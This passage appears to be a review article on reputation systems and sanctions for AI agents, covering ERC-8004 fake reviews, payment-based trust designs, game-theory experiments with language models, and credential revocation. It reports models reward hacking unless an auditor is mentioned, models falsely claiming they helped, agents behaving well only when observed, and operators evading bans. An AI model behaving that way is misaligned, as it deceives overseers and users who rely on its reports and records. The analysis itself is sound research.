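|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with at least one review | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviews flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Reviewed agents with no reviews left | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

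On the three blockchains together, 82% of the reviewed agents had no reviews left.

The method could easily flag innocent people. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may send money to thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as a shared source of funds, but they don't mention excluding exchanges. A platform that gives each new user a small starting balance would cause the same problem.

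The reviews with proof of payment give some reason to worry about this. The method flagged 713 of the 770 on Base (92.6%), the same rate as for reviews with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claim of payment means little, because nobody verifies it. But they also matched 669 of the 770 to actual payments, nearly all of which went through the same escrow service, so at least 612 of the flagged reviews refer to a payment that took place. The published figures don't show whether owners paid their own agents, reviewers copied the details of other people's payments, or the reviewers were real customers whose wallets a platform had funded.

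The method can also miss fraud, since a careful cheat can fund each wallet from a different source. On Base, somebody used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave a perfect score to ten agents. All but one of the wallets then became inactive. The shared-funding rule ignores smart contracts, so the researchers had to trace this group separately, through the contract's operator.

Other patterns make it unlikely that most reviewers are independent customers. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common source wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents. Automated reviews aren't always self-praise, however. Almost three quarters of those reviews gave a score of 70, an odd score to choose for advertising. For agents there that had other reviews left, removing the flagged ones raised scores by a median of 9 points. The reviews might come from somebody's testing program. On Ethereum, removing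 the flagged reviews lowered scores by a median of 11 points, and by 16 for agents that offered a service, which looks much more like owners promoting their agents.

The percentages in the table are rough estimates of how much reviewing is coordinated, not a count of frauds. The case against relying on the registry doesn't depend on them, because hardly any of the reviews come with evidence of a transaction.

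Two smaller studies of Ethereum are consistent with these findings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains 980 reviews from 197 wallets, and no reviewer had withdrawn a review. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that agents rarely review one another.

### Repairing the reviews

Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting only reviews that refer to a real payment or a confirmed task. They haven't tested this, and requiring payment alone may not prevent fake reviews. An owner can pay their own agent from a second wallet and lose only the transaction fees, unless a platform keeps a share of each payment.

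They also suggest grouping reviewers by the source of their money and limiting each group's influence. This is untested too, and it has the same weaknesses as the flagging method. Customers of the same exchange might all have to share one vote, and a cheat would get several votes by using several exchanges.

Replacing the average rating with the median would help popular agents, since a cheat would need to write about half of an agent's reviews to control its score. But the average reviewed agent on Ethereum has only two reviews.

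*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of work and giving more weight to results that experts have checked. An agent's five hundred successful bug fixes would then not count towards its reputation for security audits. This is sensible, but so far it's only a design.

### Ratings from a buyer's own network

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculate ratings from payments rather than reviews. They use data from x402, a system that lets a program pay a website automatically, usually in digital dollars. Their dataset covers 66 million payments over 157 days in 2026. The payments total only $6.1 million, and the median is one cent.

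Suppose an agent has paid $4 to a weather service and now needs a translation service. Anduin looks for other customers of the weather service who have also paid a particular translator. Say one paid $8 to each service and another paid $1 to each. In the simplest version, trust again flows through pipes, each as wide as the amount paid. All of it has to pass through the agent's own $4 pipe, so the translator's rating is 4. The version that did best overall multiplies the width of that pipe by the number of shared customers, which is two here, so the rating is 8.

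The owner of a useless translation service can invent customers, but an invented customer counts only if it has paid the weather service, and the owner doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that the translation service's rating can't exceed what the owner has spent this way, no matter how many wallets the owner uses. The proof assumes that the owner doesn't control any service the agent already uses and that no honest customer has paid the translation service.

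Of 813 buyers who went on to pay a provider that was new to them, 23% chose the one at the top of their Anduin list. Counting shared customers did equally well but was much easier to manipulate. Simulated attackers could reach the top of all 813 lists for $358 under the simple count, but needed $8,259 under Anduin, or 20% of everything those buyers had spent. Reaching only the biggest buyer cost $291, about 2% of what that buyer had spent.

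But Anduin predicts what buyers will buy, and doesn't measure whether they were happy with it. If the booking agent took a $200 deposit and reserved nothing, Anduin would count the payment as a recommendation worth $200. The guarantee against fake customers wouldn't help, because the cheated travellers are real. Like other personalised ratings, Anduin is no use to a buyer with no history, and most buyers in the data have very little. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 made another payment in the 30 days after the ratings were calculated. Anduin also can't rate a provider that nobody has paid yet.

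All four authors worked at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that most x402 payments use. Circle would benefit if people trusted these markets more. The main result is a proof that others can check, but Circle's researchers chose which attacks to simulate.

### Limiting the money at risk

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, accept that some sellers will cheat and try to limit how much they can take. Each agent extends a certain amount of trust to others, measured in money. A payment then works like this:

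1. The buyer's software looks for a chain of trust from the buyer to the seller, directly or through other agents, with enough unused trust to cover the price.
2. If it finds one, the payment goes through, and that amount of trust becomes unavailable to other payments.
3. If the buyer is satisfied, the trust becomes available again, and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by the amount paid.
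4. If the buyer complains, the trust is gone for good.

If honest agents have extended $200 of trust in total to a group of fraudsters, the fraudsters can never have more than $200 of honest buyers' money at risk at any one time, however many names they use. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with up to 10,000 fake names. Under two simpler rules, which added up good reviews or past payments, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of names. A new seller can get its first trust by paying a non-refundable fee equal to that trust, like the entry fees in the theory.

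Fraudsters can also pose as buyers and complain about honest sellers to destroy the trust between honest agents. But if chains can have at most six links, each dollar the fraudsters pay to honest agents can destroy at most five dollars of trust.

The system also stops many honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from real Ethereum transactions between 1,055 participants. Even with the most generous limits on trust chains, only half of the attempted payments went through, mostly because there wasn't enough trust between buyer and seller. In a much denser artificial network, all the payments went through. Approving a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, which is reasonable for a $200 deposit but far too much for a typical x402 payment of one cent.

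The limit also applies only to what can be stolen at one time. If a buyer doesn't respond before a deadline, the system treats the transaction as successful and restores the trust. Travellers may not notice a missing reservation for weeks, so the booking agent could steal $200, wait for the deadline and steal another $200. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that a later deadline would tie up trust for longer.

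Luo works for Google, which created the A2A protocol for agents, and Kate works partly for Mysten Labs, a blockchain company. Both firms have an interest in agents being able to trade safely.

### Ratings on eBay are inflated too

Human marketplaces have inflated ratings as well, but on eBay the ratings still work to some extent. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, found that the average eBay seller had 99.3% positive ratings and the median seller had 100%. Ratings are this high partly because many unhappy buyers leave no feedback.

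Even so, a good record is worth money. For *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had an established seller of vintage postcards sell similar lots under his usual name and under new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more under the established name, a premium such a seller would lose by starting again under a new one. One or two bad ratings did not clearly affect the prices that the new names got. Klein and colleagues also found that the conduct of eBay's sellers improved once buyers could complain without fear of retaliation.

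Nobody seems to have measured a similar premium for agents with good ERC-8004 scores. Xiong and colleagues leave the scores' effects on business to future research.

eBay and ERC-8004 differ mainly in where their ratings come from. eBay's ratings are too positive, but they normally follow a purchase, whereas most ERC-8004 reviews include no evidence of one. eBay sellers can still buy fake praise, but they pay a fee on each sale, so it costs them more than a fraction of a cent. eBay can also close a seller's account.

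### Open registration or agents?

Most of ERC-8004's problems would also occur in a registry of plumbers with the same rules. Anyone could register a thousand invented plumbers and praise them from a hundred wallets without using a language model. The fixes that Xiong and colleagues propose would be much the same for plumbers.

Agents make some problems with reputation systems worse because they sell services for a cent, and few people would bother to review a purchase that small. Professional checks are also too expensive: Ramji and colleagues mention an evaluation service with a minimum of about $1, a hundred times the typical payment. A registry for agents therefore has to collect its evidence automatically, which makes the evidence easier to fake in bulk.

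Comparing ERC-8004 with eBay can't show how much each factor matters, because eBay is older, has a central operator, charges fees and handles far more money. A better comparison would be a closed marketplace for agents, where the operators have proved who they are and only paying customers can leave reviews. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect new failures even when several organisations run agents under shared rules, because the organisations' interests differ. There don't seem to be any public figures on ratings, complaints or expulsions from a closed agent marketplace.

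Open registration and unverified reviews are therefore the most likely cause of most of the failures, although nobody has shown that a closed marketplace for agents does better. A verified operator could still change an agent's configuration and keep its well-reviewed name. The registries also record scores but not what agents did after receiving them, so they can't show whether a bad review has ever changed an agent's behaviour.

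## Do language-model agents respond to their own reputations?

Suppose the booking agent gets bad reviews for stealing deposits, and thefts then become rarer. The agent may be protecting its rating, travellers may be avoiding it, or somebody may have changed its configuration.

A reputation system can reduce misconduct by changing how an agent behaves or by steering customers away from agents that behave badly. Only the first is pressure on the agent itself, but the two can look the same in the statistics. Suppose two agents handle 50 bookings each, and one of them steals every tenth deposit. That makes five thefts per 100 bookings. If bad reviews then leave the thief with only five of every 100 bookings, the rate drops to one theft per 200 bookings, although neither agent behaves any differently.

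In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), agents play a giving game over many generations. If the more successful agents shape the next generation, this selection can make the group more cooperative even when no agent responds to its own record. To test whether agents respond to their own reputations, researchers have to keep the agents the same and look at what each one does.

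### Agents that write reputations for one another

The best-known experiment is RepuNet, described by Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. They gave 20 agents names and short biographies that described half as self-interested and half as altruistic. All ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the first of three games, the prisoner's dilemma, two agents who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

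After each encounter, the agents assessed their partner and themselves in writing, and gave each a score. They also decided whether to stay in contact with the partner, and could gossip about it to others. A control group had memories and a network of contacts, but no reputations or gossip. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Joining an energy-saving programme | Keeping an investment agreement |
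|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The prisoner's dilemma gave similar results with two other models, Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These effects are large, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from agents protecting their own reputations. Agents also cut off partners with bad reputations, which isolated defectors. And the self-assessment prompt asked agents about their own trustworthiness and willingness to help, which may have made them more trustworthy and helpful even if no other agent had judged them. None of the comparisons removes only the choice of partners or only the self-assessments.

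### A game without a choice of partners

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the agent's own response. In its main game, one agent (the donor) can give another (the recipient) a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. Agents take turns in the two roles, the experimenters pair them at random, and no pair meets twice, so a recipient can never return the favour. In one condition, the recipient then posts a public message about the donor, in a tone that ranges from praise to harsh criticism. In the other, nobody else learns what the donor did.

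If agents help only those with a clean record, a donor who always helps pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. Let γ be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the current one. Helping is then worth

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

An agent that refuses gets nothing, since nobody will help it again. So an agent does at least as well by helping if γ is at least c/b. If the helper gives up 1 and the recipient gains 5, an agent should help as long as it values the next round at 20% or more of the current one. Everybody refusing is also stable, so gossip makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

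Zhu and colleagues tested eight models five times each. They classify the last four in the table as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Helped without gossip | Helped with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
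| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

The most informative case is DeepSeek's reasoning mode, which helped every time, including in the first round, when no messages about anyone existed yet. So it can't just have been rewarding recipients with good records. The most likely explanation is that it expected to have a record of its own. Its written reflections support this, since they mention building a good reputation so that others will help later.

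The prompt strongly encouraged this. It described the agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and the recipient's message as permanent and visible to all future agents. The agents' behavior also varied with the incentives, which suggests that they did not just take this description of the message as a hint to behave. When Zhu and colleagues ran games with a known last round, in which a selfish agent has no reason to help, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip. These models also tended to help more when the prompt gave future rounds more weight. A mere hint should have worked about equally well in all these conditions.

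The models may still have recognised a textbook game instead of working out the consequences of a bad record. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) points out that such cooperation relies on social reasoning from the model's original training, not on learning from the payoffs. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found some evidence of such recognition in Qwen 2.5, a family of small open models. In a game where players contribute to a common pot, the largest version contributed more when the prompt said that the game had no fixed end. But when Teo announced the final round of a game, it almost always contributed as much as before. It seems to have responded to the type of game but not to the number of rounds left. A booking agent's prompt on a real platform won't explain which game it is playing.

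### Fines for free riders

Other experiments let agents fine one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents each get 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds and choose how many to put in a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so everyone gains if all contribute, but each agent does best by keeping its own tokens. Every round, each agent also chooses between a group that allows fines and rewards and one that doesn't. In the first group, an agent can spend one token to fine another agent three.

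Meta's Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as humans in an earlier study, while OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed only 5.4. The humans punished more often than they rewarded, and all the models did the opposite. Agents got new labels every round and so could not acquire reputations, which makes the study better evidence of whether models impose sanctions than of how they respond to them. o1-mini did seem to respond to sanctions, but mainly by avoiding them. It chose the group with fines only 28% of the time, and when it contributed nothing in the other group, it gave the lack of enforcement there as its reason.

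Teo compared the same kind of game with and without fines. The option to punish lowered the Qwen models' contributions in the final round by between 0.3 and 2.3 tokens, whereas it raises humans' contributions by about 12 of 20 tokens.

Contributions may have fallen for reasons other than the models ignoring sanctions. Three of the six model sizes fined generous agents more than stingy ones, which gives an agent that wants to avoid fines a reason to contribute less. The contribution prompts in Teo's appendix also give an agent's past earnings without mentioning fines, so agents may not have known why they had lost tokens. The largest model is a better test because it fined mostly low contributors, and its contributions still fell slightly, from 8.0 to 7.5 tokens. Teo's single-author draft covers one family of older models, so the result may not apply to today's agents.

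Measures that discipline people may not work on models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in the prisoner's dilemma, where people typically cooperate 20% to 50% of the time. Every model either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated.

### Newer models and the threat of an audit

No published study seems to have repeated the gossip experiments with the newest models. The closest recent evidence is about auditing. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to make its work look successful. In one condition, a note said that a human auditor reviewed every change the agent made to a file.

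With this note, Kimi K3 cheated in 43% of cases, down from 95%. The note also reduced cheating by GPT-5.6, but it made no difference with the DeepSeek and Qwen models, and the overall effect missed the threshold set in advance. Like a reputation system, an auditor depends on the agent behaving differently because somebody will see what it did.

The same study is a reason not to rely too much on what models write about their motives. When asked about cheating in the abstract, the DeepSeek and Qwen models were the most likely to give deterrence as their reason for refusing, yet they were the ones that ignored the auditor. So DeepSeek's reflections about reputation in the gossip game are weaker evidence than its actions there.

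The table shows the conditions under which agents did or didn't respond.

| Experiment | Lasting names | Memory | What the prompt mentions | Better conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Yes | Yes, also in the control group | Reputations | Yes, but partly through choice of partners |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Own history and public messages, supplied each time | A permanent public record | Yes |
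| Piedrahita and colleagues | No | Last five rounds | Fines and rewards | No direct comparison |
| Teo | Same group throughout, anonymous fines | Past contributions and earnings | Fines, when deciding whom to punish | No |
| *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* | Not tested | Not tested | A human auditor | Only in some models |

In every case where agents clearly improved, the prompt included a statement that somebody would judge or check their conduct. Memory alone wasn't enough, since the control group in RepuNet also had it. Zhu and colleagues found that letting agents keep notes on their reflections helped some weaker models but wasn't the main cause of cooperation. Nobody has tested whether agents would still improve if they had lasting names and public records but had to find out for themselves that these mattered.

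### Does a sanction need a memory?

Hu and colleagues think such experiments miss the point. They call reputation "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents, and compare rating one to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, whose separate personality states may not remember what the others did. The score belongs to the name, but a different personality may be in charge next time. Operators can change what is behind a name, and Hu and colleagues also argue that the agent itself doesn't durably remember a sanction, doesn't feel it as a loss, and has no stable character for it to correct.

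A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it, so a bad rating doesn't change the model. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a "virtual jail". If somebody writes into an agent's context that it has been punished, the agent may express remorse and promise to do better, but the effect disappears once the context resets.

Deterrence doesn't require a memory of having been punished. Most people who don't shoplift have never been arrested for it. DeepSeek's reasoning mode helped in the first round of the gossip game, when it had no earlier sanction to remember. An agent needs the relevant information when it acts, and somebody can supply that every time. The booking agent could look up its public rating and latest reviews at the start of each session.

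Hu and colleagues reply that external memory isn't really the agent's own, because an operator can delete or edit it without the agent noticing, and outsiders can plant false memories. A public record helps somewhat, because the agent can compare its private notes with the reviews, but only if the operator lets it read them. An operator who plans to steal deposits has a reason to block access to the reviews, while one who wants the agent to protect its rating does not. External memory can therefore make an honest operator's agent sensitive to sanctions, but a dishonest operator can remove that sensitivity.

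They also argue that agents can't learn from each other's punishment, since each has only its own context. That's true of agents with no shared source of information, but in the gossip game every agent could read about every other agent, and most models became less willing to help an agent that kept refusing. An agent that can read such a record can see what happens to those who cheat.

### Does a sanction have to hurt?

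Hu and colleagues argue that reputation works only if the party with the bad reputation experiences it as a loss. They cite brain research in which social exclusion activates a region also involved in physical pain. They also cite a survey of 3,559 people, who wanted to punish AI systems but recognised that this would achieve neither deterrence nor retribution.

Deterrence may not require an agent that can suffer, although retribution may well require one. A chess program gives up a pawn to save its queen, and nobody thinks that losing the queen would hurt it. It only needs a goal that the loss would interfere with. The agents in the gossip game had the goal of maximising their own payoff, and the reasoning models helped more when the prompt gave future payoffs more weight. They were responding to a stated future loss, whether or not they felt anything.

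The best evidence that calculation isn't enough comes from research, cited by Hu and colleagues, on patients with brain injuries who reason normally but have lost the bodily feelings that usually guide decisions. These patients fail badly in social life, which suggests that reasoning can't replace those feelings. People with ordinary feelings mind being disliked even when it does them no other harm, so they protect their reputations without anyone telling them to.

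An agent without such feelings will protect its reputation only if its goal gives it a reason to. A bad rating gets in the way if the booking agent is instructed to increase revenue over the next year, but it is irrelevant if the agent is instructed to collect as many deposits as possible today. The pressure on the agent therefore depends on its instructions, which the operator can change, and on how far ahead they make it look.

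### Does a sanction need a stable character?

The premise about character seems the strongest of the three. Hu and colleagues describe an agent's personality as a role the model plays, which a prompt can replace. The personality can also change unintentionally. In one study they cite, conversations that resembled therapy or philosophy made models drift from their usual assistant character about seven times as fast.

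Sanctions can still work on an agent that drifts, just as a taxi driver avoids speeding fines whatever mood they are in. But they depend on whether the agent's response to sanctions stays the same, and the experiments support Hu and colleagues on that question. The auditor's note more than halved Kimi K3's cheating but had no effect on the DeepSeek and Qwen models. An operator who replaced one model with another could therefore remove an agent's sensitivity to being watched, perhaps without knowing it. Even the same model's results could vary widely between runs. In the gossip game, Qwen3's average of 69% had a standard error of 24 percentage points over five runs.

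If future models kept learning while in use, a bad rating could change them permanently. Hu and colleagues accept that this would partly solve the memory problem, but say it would make the agent's behaviour even less stable. Some of that instability is desirable, because a sanction is meant to change behaviour, for example by making an agent stop stealing after bad reviews. But training can also have side effects. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that models trained to write insecure code without saying so began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Similarly, learning from reviews might make an agent more honest about deposits but worse at something nobody had reviewed.

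Hu and colleagues object that RepuNet worked only because the experimenters kept names and configurations fixed and allowed no manipulation. The gossip study included two manipulative agents, which always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still did better than these two, but the experimenters again controlled the names and configurations. "Structurally inapplicable" seems too strong, because some agents with fixed weights and no apparent feelings do respond to the prospect of a record. But they have done so only where somebody set up their goals, memories and prompts so that the record mattered.

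### Good behaviour only where somebody is watching

Reputation gives an agent no reason to behave well when nobody will record what it does. In the gossip game, every reasoning model helped at least 69% of the time with gossip and never helped without it. GPT-4o mini still helped in 36% of cases without gossip, so it was less sensitive to the sanction but more generous when unobserved. A platform that relies on agents' sensitivity to sanctions may therefore end up with agents that are less inclined to behave well when unobserved.

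The prompts told these agents to be self-interested, so zero isn't a fair estimate of how a normal commercial agent behaves when unobserved. Developers train their models to be honest, and many agents presumably honour bookings without thinking about ratings. A reputation system adds little discipline for those agents.

Suppose, though, that the booking agent does weigh its owner's future income, as in the earlier calculation. It then gains from a theft whenever the chance that the theft is recorded is below about 47%. If it can tell which travellers write reviews, it would gain most by honouring their bookings and stealing from the others. Its rating would then be excellent and would accurately reflect how it treats reviewers, but would be no use to a traveller who never writes reviews.

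An agent can build a record quickly with small jobs and then use it to cheat on a single big one, which Hu and colleagues call "speed washing". The agent may not have planned this from the start, but may reach a job where cheating gains it more than its reputation is worth. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate reputation for each subject area, much as *AgentReputation* does. A reputation system could also keep separate records for jobs of different value, so that an agent with 3,000 honoured bookings of $20 would still be treated as new when it took a booking of $2,000.

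An agent can also protect its rating without improving its conduct. When Zhu and colleagues let donors report on their own actions, some weaker models refused to help and then claimed they had helped, while the strong reasoning models mostly stayed honest. On a blockchain where a fake review costs a fraction of a cent, buying good reviews is the cheapest response to a bad rating, so an agent that responds to its score might be worse for the registry than one that ignores it.

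Secret checks would help with the first of these problems. If the platform sends some travellers who look like people who never leave reviews, the agent can't safely treat any booking as unobserved. This works only if the agent can't recognise the checks.

### How could one tell?

A convincing experiment would give the booking agent an ordinary business goal and a temptation to steal that it sometimes gives in to, because experimenters can't measure deterrence in an agent that never steals. They would keep its configuration fixed and assign it the same number of travellers whatever its rating, so that a drop in thefts couldn't be due to having fewer customers. Bad ratings would instead reduce its fee per booking.

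They would also have to separate the penalty a bad rating brings from the words that describe it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) explains that if deterrence is at work, compliance should rise with the size and likelihood of the penalty and shouldn't depend on the rule's wording. But when daycare centres in a well-known study introduced a fine for late pickups, more parents came late, because they saw the fine as a price. An agent might likewise treat a bad rating as the price of a deposit.

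The table compares an agent that responds to the consequences of a bad rating with one that reacts only to words such as "rating" or "permanent record".

| What the experimenters change, and tell the agent | Agent that responds to the cost | Agent that reacts to the words |
|---|---|---|
| A bad rating costs twice as much | Steals less | No change |
| Ratings no longer affect fees | Steals more | No change |
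| Ratings become random | Steals more | No change |
| The agent's name will expire tomorrow | Steals more | No change |
| The rating gets a meaningless name but has the same effect | No change | Steals more |

Zhu and colleagues have done part of this by varying the length of the game and how much future payoffs counted, and the reasoning models mostly passed. But their agents got the full rules each time. On a real platform, the agent would have to work out from its reviews and income that stealing had cost it money, perhaps weeks after the theft. So the experiment should also include delayed reviews, fresh sessions in which the agent can find its record but nobody mentions it, and bookings that appear unobserved.

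Passing all these tests would show only that the tested configuration is sensitive to sanctions. Kimi K3 and the Qwen models reacted so differently to the same auditor that the tests would need to be repeated whenever the operator changed the model.

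## What happens when an agent's access is withdrawn?

A platform can block an agent without knowing whether the agent responds to sanctions. How well the block protects travellers depends on how quickly it takes effect and how easily somebody can get around it.

### From a report to a refusal

Suppose the booking agent has a credential from an independent registrar, and that payment services check it. Exclusion then takes five steps:

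1. A traveller who finds somebody else in the apartment sends the registrar a report, with the agent's identifier and its signed booking confirmation. Chan and colleagues want other agents to be able to report incidents too.
2. The registrar investigates and finds that the agent kept the deposit without booking anything.
3. The registrar revokes the credential, which means that it withdraws its signed statement before the expiry date.
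4. The payment services learn about the revocation.
5. The next time the agent tries to take a deposit, the payment service checks the credential and refuses.

The fourth step is necessary because the registrar can't delete the agent's copy of the credential. The signature on that copy is still mathematically valid, so a service that hasn't been notified of the revocation will accept it.

The effect of revocation also depends on who issued the credential. Under Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes the agent's keys and can withdraw one that a thief has copied, but a dishonest operator won't withdraw their own keys. If the payment service checks the whole chain of delegation, revoking the booking agent's credential also disables every sub-agent that depends on it. Sub-agents with separate credentials can keep operating until the registrar finds them.

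### How long a banned agent can carry on

A registrar can tell services that it has revoked an agent's credential in several ways. It can issue credentials that last only a day and stop renewing that agent's, publish a list of revoked credentials that services download regularly, or let services check a credential each time they deal with an agent. The table assumes that the booking agent steals one $200 deposit every hour, day and night.

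| Method | Longest delay after revocation | Further thefts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential that lasts 24 hours | 24 hours | Up to 24 | Honest agents must keep renewing |
| Revocation list, downloaded every hour | 1 hour | About 1 | Every service must keep its copy up to date |
| Check on every call | Seconds | Perhaps one in progress | The registrar must always be online, and may learn whom each agent deals with |

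For the first two methods, the average delay is about half the maximum. A registrar can also combine them and leave expired credentials off the list.

Checks on every call suit systems like the Chinese one, where the agent already creates a new proof for each request. But if the registrar goes offline, services have to either refuse all agents or accept them all. If they accept them all, a fraudster can get a banned agent back in by attacking the registrar's servers.

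The choice of revocation method makes little difference to losses from stolen deposits. If nobody notices the thefts until the first traveller arrives three weeks after they begin, the agent has already taken 504 deposits, or $100,800. Replacing 24-hour credentials with instant checks would prevent at most $4,800 in further losses. Fast revocation is much more useful against misconduct that people notice immediately, such as a flood of spam calls.

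### Where an agent can be cut off

A registrar's decision has an effect only where somebody checks credentials. Companies the agent depends on can also cut it off, but each sees only part of what it does.

| Who blocks the agent | What they can see | How the agent can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Requests to that site, which may look like a person's | Use another site, or return in disguise |
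| Marketplace | Messages, orders and complaints on that marketplace | Use a new account or another marketplace |
| Payment network | Payments and disputes at many businesses, but usually not what the agent promised | Use somebody else's account or another way to pay |
| Model provider | The agent's instructions and what it reads and writes | Switch to another model |
| Hosting company | Who rents the computer and how much traffic it has | Move to another host or a computer at home |

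The model provider can best see why the agent stole, because an instruction to keep deposits would appear in the text it processes. But an operator can easily replace the provider, and MJ Rathbun's operator switched between providers so that no single one saw everything.

Payment networks have less information about the agent but are harder to leave, because banks verify their customers' identities. They are also starting to identify agents. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Cloudflare began working with Visa and Mastercard in October 2025 on protocols that help shops tell legitimate shopping agents from malicious bots.

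An operator can avoid model providers by using an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download and can't recall the copies. If the operator also runs the model on their own computer, there is no hosting company to complain to. Only the internet provider and the other services the agent relies on can then cut it off. A payment network can still stop an agent that steals deposits, because the agent needs a way to receive money, but an agent that writes insulting blog posts needs only somewhere to publish them.

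### Punishing those who deal with a banned agent

A ban by one marketplace achieves little if the next one lets the agent in. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of ostracism in which compliant systems refuse to deal with a sanctioned agent or face sanctions themselves.

The proposal doesn't depend on whether agents are conscious. Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that society can assign separately, so an agent could be sanctioned without having the right to vote. They are particularly concerned about agents without an owner, such as one that might earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner has died. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue.

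One proposal is modeled on maritime law. Shipowners are often far away or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and have it sold if the owner doesn't appear and pay. Under the proposal, a court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its core software.

Ostracism works only if enough participants enforce the ban to make ignoring it unprofitable. Suppose a hotel earns $50 a month from a banned booking agent and $5,000 from other partners. Each month there's a 10% chance that the other partners notice, and those enforcing the ban then avoid the hotel for a month. If all of them enforce it, the hotel can expect to lose $500 a month by dealing with the agent, so it will refuse. If only 5% of its other business comes from partners enforcing the ban, the expected loss is $25, and the hotel does better by keeping the agent as a customer. The ban starts to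 work when those partners account for more than 10% of the hotel's other business. A large payment network could pass that threshold alone, while a group of small websites would struggle to.

Ostracism also makes mistakes more harmful. A hotel that knows a booking agent is innocent still can't safely deal with it, because others would punish the hotel for doing so.

### Which successors should inherit a ban?

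A ship is a single valuable object, so its owner can't sail it somewhere else while it is under arrest, but an operator whose agent is blocked can run another copy within minutes. Because money can't be copied, seizing an agent's money should work better than blocking its software.

Leibo and colleagues want an agent to have a "stable locus" through which others can identify it and hold it to its obligations. They suggest using a cryptographic address or registration with a trusted authority. If an agent is banned, an authority that knows who registered it could apply the ban to its successor, but a new cryptographic address need not have any visible connection to the old one.

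So an ostracism scheme needs a rule for which agents inherit a ban, and none of the obvious rules works in every case:

- If agents inherit bans through their code, a small edit may be enough to escape, while an honest firm that uses the same open-source software may get banned.
- If they inherit bans through their principal, an operator can't escape by rewriting the agent. But this requires a reliable link to the principal, and an ownerless agent has none.
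- If they inherit bans through money, an agent whose servers a banned agent paid for would be banned too. This could work for ownerless agents, but it would also catch agents that had merely sold the banned one a service, unless someone checked what each payment was for.

The operator of a banned agent would like the agent's successor to keep credit for the 3,000 bookings that went well. A sensible rule would make anyone who claims an old agent's record inherit its bans too. A successor that claims nothing would start as a newcomer, and whether that is a sufficient penalty depends on how much money the operator loses by starting over.

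### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon has spent more than a year trying to exclude a shopping agent that doesn't identify itself. The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional part of Perplexity's Comet browser and can shop from a customer's Amazon account. In the letter *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Perplexity had an obvious reason to refuse, since Amazon had already told the company that its agents weren't welcome.

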